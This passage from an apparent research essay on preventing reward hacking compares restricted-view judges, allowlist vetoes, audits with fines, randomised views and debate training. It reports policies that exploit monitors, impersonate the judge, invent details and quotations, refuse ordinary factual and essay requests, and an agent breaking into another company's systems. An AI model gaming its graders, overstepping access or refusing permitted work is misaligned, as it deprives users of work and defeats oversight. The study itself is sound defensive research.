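An action-only veto can also fail when a policy is trained against it. *Steering RL Training*, which compares ways to prevent reward hacking, found cases where the policy learned to exploit flaws in the monitor, as in Wong and colleagues' coding runs.

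A fixed program is harder to manipulate. It can veto any run that edits the test files, opens the record of a customer outside the conversation, or contacts an address that isn't on an approved list. The approved list is especially useful because the developer doesn't have to foresee each kind of attack. A rule against contacting any unapproved system would have covered breaking into Hugging Face, which no one would have thought to prohibit specifically. The software around the agent has to log those contacts where the agent can't alter the log, or the veto will have the same flaw as the benchmarks in the Berkeley audit.

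## Whether any restricted view can support a judgement of overall quality

A list of approved addresses can stop an agent from breaking into another company's computers, but it doesn't show whether the agent's report is good. To reward overall quality while keeping persuasive text away from the judge, a developer needs a view that includes the information about quality and leaves out that text. A short argument from definitions, not a published theorem, shows how much information such a view must include.

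### Two stories with the same summary

Let $q(y)$ be the true quality of an output $y$, on the same scale as the judge's scores. Suppose two outputs share a view, so that $f(y_1)=f(y_2)$, but $y_1$ is better by $d$. The judge receives the same input both times and gives both outputs the same score $s$. Then

$$d = \big(q(y_1)-s\big)+\big(s-q(y_2)\big) \le |q(y_1)-s|+|s-q(y_2)|,$$

so at least one of the two errors is $d/2$ or more. If two lighthouse stories have the same 40-word plot summary and deserve an 8 and a 3, the safest score is 5.5, which is wrong by 2.5 each time. A more capable judge would do no better. Neither would one that varies its verdicts at random, because the inequality also holds for average errors.

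Conversely, if a developer wants every error to stay below $\varepsilon$, any two outputs that share a view must differ in quality by less than $2\varepsilon$. A view that cuts text therefore has to keep every passage that could change the quality by $2\varepsilon$ or more. In a story, that means nearly every passage, since one bad line near the end can spoil the rest. A crude view might still be enough to weed out the worst stories, but training often compares attempts of similar quality, so $\varepsilon$ has to be small.

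A restricted view could technically support a judgement of overall quality if it were a single number, the story's true quality. It would contain none of the policy's prose, and the judge could copy it without error. But producing that number requires reading and assessing the whole story, so whatever produces it is doing the judging.

The bound describes the worst pair, but typical errors can be much smaller. The lowest possible mean squared error is the average variance in quality among outputs that share a view. Before training, this variance may be low because a model that constructs good plots usually also writes good prose. During training, the prose can get worse while the summaries stay the same.

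### How many messages a view can carry

This bound concerns only one of the three conditions for restriction to help, which is whether the judge can settle the question from the view. How much the judge can be persuaded depends partly on how many different messages the view can carry. A view that shows only a letter from four options can carry four messages. For 30,000 questions, a developer can run the judge on every letter in 120,000 calls and know before training which ones it accepts.

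Twenty yes-or-no answers about a story can form $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, different messages. At 100 judgements a second, testing them all takes about three hours. A program can then search the results for anomalies, such as a message that scores higher when a fault is added. This is practical only if the judge sees nothing but the twenty answers. If it also reads the prompt, every message has to be tested again for each prompt, which would take about ten years for 30,000 prompts.

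A developer cannot test every possible 300-word story. Even with only two choices for each word, there would be $2^{300}$ stories, or about $2\times10^{90}$. Testing a sample of ordinary stories reveals little about the unusual ones that a policy might produce.

### An extractor and a judge are together one judge

For a story, the twenty answers usually come from a language model, the extractor $E$. The final score $J(E(y))$ is still a function of the full text $y$, so a single judge reading the whole story could in principle return the same scores. Splitting the work between two models therefore gives no protection by itself. Any gain has to come from asking the extractor narrower questions than "How good is this?"

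Narrow questions help because a person can check the answers, such as whether the keeper opens the letter before the storm, and a developer can then measure the extractor's error rate for each question. They also limit how much each answer affects the score. With twenty equally weighted questions, a policy that misleads the extractor on three of them gains at most 15% of the scale, whereas one that misleads a judge of the whole story can gain all of it.

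But two stories with the same twenty answers can still differ greatly in quality, just as a padded report can get a perfect score for its claims. Adding questions reduces the number of such pairs but can't eliminate them unless one question is about the story as a whole, and that question brings back the original problem.

### What happens to quality that earns nothing

Outputs that look the same to the judge earn the same reward, so a fault it can't see brings no gain by itself. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, show that it matters whether a fault is only hidden or also rewarded. They trained small Qwen and Llama policies with small reward models, which output a score directly, and used two larger reward models as the standard of quality.

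The small reward models were given complete responses but could not distinguish correct ones from incorrect ones. When a user suggested a wrong answer, responses that adopted it earned about the same reward as those that didn't, although the larger models rated the adopting responses 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower. The policies still hardly became more likely to adopt such suggestions, since doing so earned little or no extra reward.

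The reward models did give higher scores to other habits. The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident, specific answers, and policies trained with it invented details in 97% to 100% of their answers to questions about studies, laws or towns that don't exist. The Llama reward model gave higher scores to answers that looked diligent. The two policies trained with it left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21% before training, and typically explained how to look up the answer instead.

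Economists have studied the same problem in people. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses proposals to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill the skills on the test. In the paper's model, an agent divides its attention among several tasks, and a bonus for one task draws attention away from the others.

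In one result, a customer can measure whether a building contractor finishes on time but not the contractor's attention to detail, and the work is worthless without that attention. Any bonus for finishing on time would lead the contractor to attend only to speed, so the best contract pays a fixed wage. This depends on the contractor being willing to do some work without a bonus. The closest equivalent in reinforcement learning is a constant reward, which leaves the policy unchanged. If a model already writes decent stories and a developer can measure only their plots, it may be better not to train it on story writing at all.

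The result changes if the two tasks help each other. Ignoring risk, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus on the measured task is

$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}.$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are the marginal values of measured and unmeasured work. $C_{12}$ is the rate at which work on one task raises the marginal cost of work on the other, and $C_{22}$ is the rate at which the marginal cost of unmeasured work rises as the agent does more of it. Let $B_1$, $B_2$ and $C_{22}$ all be 1. If the tasks compete and $C_{12}=0.5$, the best bonus is 0.5. If each makes the other easier and $C_{12}=-0.5$, it is 1.5. Checking dates may well help a policy draw sound conclusions in a report, as in the second case, while fitting twenty plot points into 300 words probably leaves less room for good prose, as in the first.

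*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this theory to language models and proves, under its assumptions, that an agent puts too little effort into any aspect of quality that the evaluation doesn't cover. For example, suppose two aspects matter equally, quality rises with the square root of effort, and half of the agent's motivation comes from a reward that covers only one of them. The agent then puts 80% of its effort into that aspect instead of 50%.

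They call reward hacking a structural equilibrium rather than a correctable bug, but the evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. Their model assumes a fixed budget of effort. A word limit imposes such a budget, but training can also improve a model at several things at once. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, quality by the larger models' standard mostly levelled off rather than collapsing, although 41% to 66% of the final gain in reward had no matching gain in quality.

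### Less weight instead of none

A developer can choose an option between showing the judge everything and hiding the text completely. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies how much weight a decision should give to data that people can manipulate, such as a credit score.

In their model, each agent has a true quality $\eta$ and a gaming ability $\gamma$. The designer sees only $x$ and makes a decision $Y$ that should match $\eta$:

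$$x = \eta + m\beta\gamma, \qquad Y = \beta x + \beta_0$$

The weight $\beta$ appears in both equations because agents manipulate more when the data counts for more. The constant $m$ is how easy manipulation is. If $m$ and both variances are 1, and quality and gaming ability are unrelated, the expected squared error with the best $\beta_0$ is

$$(1-\beta)^2 + \beta^4.$$

The first term is the error from giving real quality too little weight. The second comes from manipulation that affects the decision.

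| Weight $\beta$ | Error from underusing quality | Error from manipulation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Trusting the data fully is as bad as ignoring it, and the best weight is 0.59. A designer who kept refitting the weight to the latest data would settle at 0.68, because each refit treats the current amount of manipulation as fixed and ignores that a lower weight would reduce it. If manipulation were three times as easy, the best weight would fall to one third and the error would rise to 0.56, still well below the error from ignoring the data.

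For a story, $x$ could be the score from a judge that reads the whole text. The model then supports keeping that score as one part of the reward, alongside narrower checks. Chen and colleagues similarly combined their claim checks with a full-text comparison, which they gave a weight of 0.1.

The numbers don't carry over to training, though. Many training methods standardize rewards among the responses to one prompt, and Yang and colleagues prove that this cancels any positive factor common to the whole group. Multiplying the judge's score by 0.59 would therefore have no effect unless the reward had other parts to weigh it against. The model also assumes that manipulation shrinks in proportion to the weight. But once a policy has learned to write pleas, adding one takes almost no effort, so it might keep writing them for a small gain.

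### Several partial views at once

Another reply is that the overall judgement can draw on several restricted views. One judge could read a story's plot summary, another its opening and a third its ending. The combination is itself a view, so the $d/2$ bound still applies, but only to stories with the same plot summary, opening and ending. If each judge controls a third of the reward, a plea in the ending can influence only the share controlled by the judge who reads it.

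However, separate judges have trouble with anything that connects the parts. Suppose one judge scores only first halves, another scores only second halves, and the reward is the average. Take two coherent stories with halves $a_1a_2$ and $b_1b_2$, and swap their endings to make $a_1b_2$ and $b_1a_2$. Each judge scores the same halves as before, so the two muddled stories get the same total reward as the two coherent ones. Improving either judge can't change this, so rewarding an ending for fitting its beginning requires a judge that sees both.

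The closest experimental evidence comes from studies of checklists, which combine many narrow questions, although the judge in these studies reads the full response. In Yang and colleagues' science run with the 8-billion-parameter model and all criteria fixed, Claude's score fell 21.5 points from its peak. At step 600, the responses met 59.5% of the criteria that asked for an example but only 41.9% of those that asked for a comparison. Comparisons depend on how facts relate to one another, so they are roughly where one would expect a set of narrow questions to fail first.

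### A different view each time

A developer can also choose the view at random, so that the policy can't rely on any one weakness. *Manipulative consumers* (Richter and Roketskiy, 2023) cites a result by Ball that random variation in the data behind a score discourages manipulation, because it is harder to identify what to manipulate. Frankel and Kartik cite work in which randomized rewards reduce gaming and improve effort.

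Those results involve people who don't know what will count, but a policy in training gets thousands of attempts and can learn what works on average. If a trick adds 4 points under one of four views and nothing under the rest, it adds 1 point on average, so training favours it. Requiring a good score under all four views would remove that gain, but the judge would then have to score every output four times.

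The same problem with endings arises when the view is random. If the judge sees one randomly chosen half of each story, the expected reward is again an average of separate scores for the two halves.

The experiments show a limited benefit. In the science runs with the 8-billion-parameter model, when about half of the criteria were randomly removed at each step, the fall from the peak was 16.4 points instead of 21.5. The share of comparison criteria that responses met also rose from 41.9% to 55.9%. When Yang and colleagues extended training to two passes through the data, the policy trained with random removal remained ahead. But a 16-point fall is still severe, and each setting was run only once.

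### Audits that read the whole output

Even if the reward has to come from a restricted view, a developer can check the full outputs separately. Yang and colleagues used Claude for such checks, which cost 20 times as much per token as the training judge. On the medical benchmark, the score given by the training judge climbed to 72%, while the score given by Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell.

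They treat this split as a sign of hacking because a constant bias in either judge would shift its curve without bending it. They acknowledge that the test can't rule out a stronger judge whose errors change along with the policy.

An automatic audit by gpt-oss-120b would have shown steady improvement in the Llama policy that refused essay requests. People discovered the trick only by reading the outputs. Audits therefore need some human reading, even if only of a few dozen outputs at a time.

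Keeping the audit out of the reward limits how much the policy can adapt to it. A developer who keeps the checkpoint with the best audit score still selects for that score, but choosing among 30 checkpoints exerts far less selection pressure than updating the policy on it at every step.

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* tested audits that do affect the reward. With probability $p$, an audit replaces the small reward model's score with the larger models' score, minus a fine that grows with the excess:

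$$R = z_g - F\cdot\max(0,\; z_p - z_g - \tau)$$

Here $z_p$ is the small model's score, $z_g$ the larger models' average score, $F$ the size of the fine and $\tau$ a tolerance. For these policies, frequent small fines worked better than rare large ones with the same expected fine, $pF$, where $p$ is the audit rate. This contradicts a classic economic theory of deterrence, which predicts that the two work equally well. Raising the audit rate from 2% to 20% at the same expected fine raised the policy's win rate with independent judges by about 4 points, while rare audits with large fines were barely better than no audits.

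One likely reason is that each training step uses a small batch. With 512 outputs per step, a 2% audit rate covers about 10, so most inflated outputs still get their full reward in that step. A 20% rate covers about 100.

Wang, Du and colleagues found that auditing only suspicious outputs had no advantage per audit over auditing random ones. Targeted audits were triggered by a threshold, which random audits don't have, and there was a small excess of outputs just below it. This is a first sign that policies can learn to avoid a predictable rule.

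### Judges that resist without a restriction

Restriction would be unnecessary if the judge couldn't be misled. False logs hardly affected the closed judges in Xu's video tests, which is some evidence of such resistance, but the logs were static and no policy had been trained against the judges.

Judge strength affects how quickly hacking develops. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, weakened a judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. A policy trained with the weakened judge learned to exploit it sooner. This suggests that a stronger judge delays hacking but may not prevent it. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, better training judges produced policies that could fool better judges.

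Brown-Cohen and Kenton go further in a post with the same title as the paper. They hypothesize that strong optimization against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find and exploit its flaws unless something in the training process prevents it. Every policy they trained alone against a judge learned to hack it.

The hypothesis is plausible, but how much it matters in practice depends on how much optimization counts as strong. In Lyu and colleagues' 36 main runs, only 12 policies exploited a pattern, even after fine-tuning to produce such patterns. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, self-praise was rare and no text addressed the grader. A developer may therefore finish training before the policy finds the worst flaw, but cannot know this in advance.

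The hypothesis also covers judges with restricted views. Restricting a judge's view reduces the number of flaws a policy can reach, but a developer can check them all only if the view is very small, such as a single letter.

### Adding an opponent

Debate training leaves the policy's output unchanged and adds a second text that contains arguments against it. At Google DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training and had no reference answers.

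The policy plays two roles, Alice and Bob:

1. Alice writes a solution.
2. Bob reads it and writes a critique.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the rest. If six votes favour Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.

Both roles train the same weights. After training, the developer uses only Alice's first response.

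For comparison, the researchers trained one policy with the judge alone and another with the true answers.

| Training reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. The absolute gain is only two points, and the researchers consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak. With the judge alone, accuracy peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising. The policy trained this way learned to write comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. These comments appeared in about 90% of its outputs 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them at 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

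Alice did not develop these habits in debate, though she still took shortcuts. Some of the difference may reflect slower training, because the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch trained Alice. But adding a round in which Alice answered Bob also helped with the weakened judge, which is better evidence that the exchange itself is useful.

The critic, Bob, caused a similar problem. In early runs without a word limit, his critiques grew long, he won on almost every problem, and accuracy collapsed. The main results required a cap on his visible text, and limits of up to 150 words worked. His hidden reasoning could be any length. Even with the cap, Bob used bold type and capital letters and insisted that solutions contained irrefutable flaws. With the weakened judge, he invented quotations from Alice's work.

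Debate therefore still needs input restriction, but applies it to the critique instead of the output. This is attractive for stories and reports because the judge can still read the whole work, and a critic could point out that an ending contradicts the opening. But the cap on the critique can also prevent the critic from explaining subtle flaws, and overall quality often depends on them.

The critic is also difficult to train well. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic, Bob, for convincing the judge of the true verdict, it improved only slowly, although it could learn to recognize correct solutions. They also cite concurrent work by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Debate can evidently make reward hacking worse if the two roles are badly balanced.

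All of these results come from mathematics, where the researchers could check the final answers. For writing quality or open-ended research, they expect a judge to have more trouble telling a sound argument from a merely plausible one. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest testing debate on such tasks with a more powerful judge that isn't used in training, whose verdicts would stand in for known correct answers. People would still need to read some of the outputs, as with any automatic audit.
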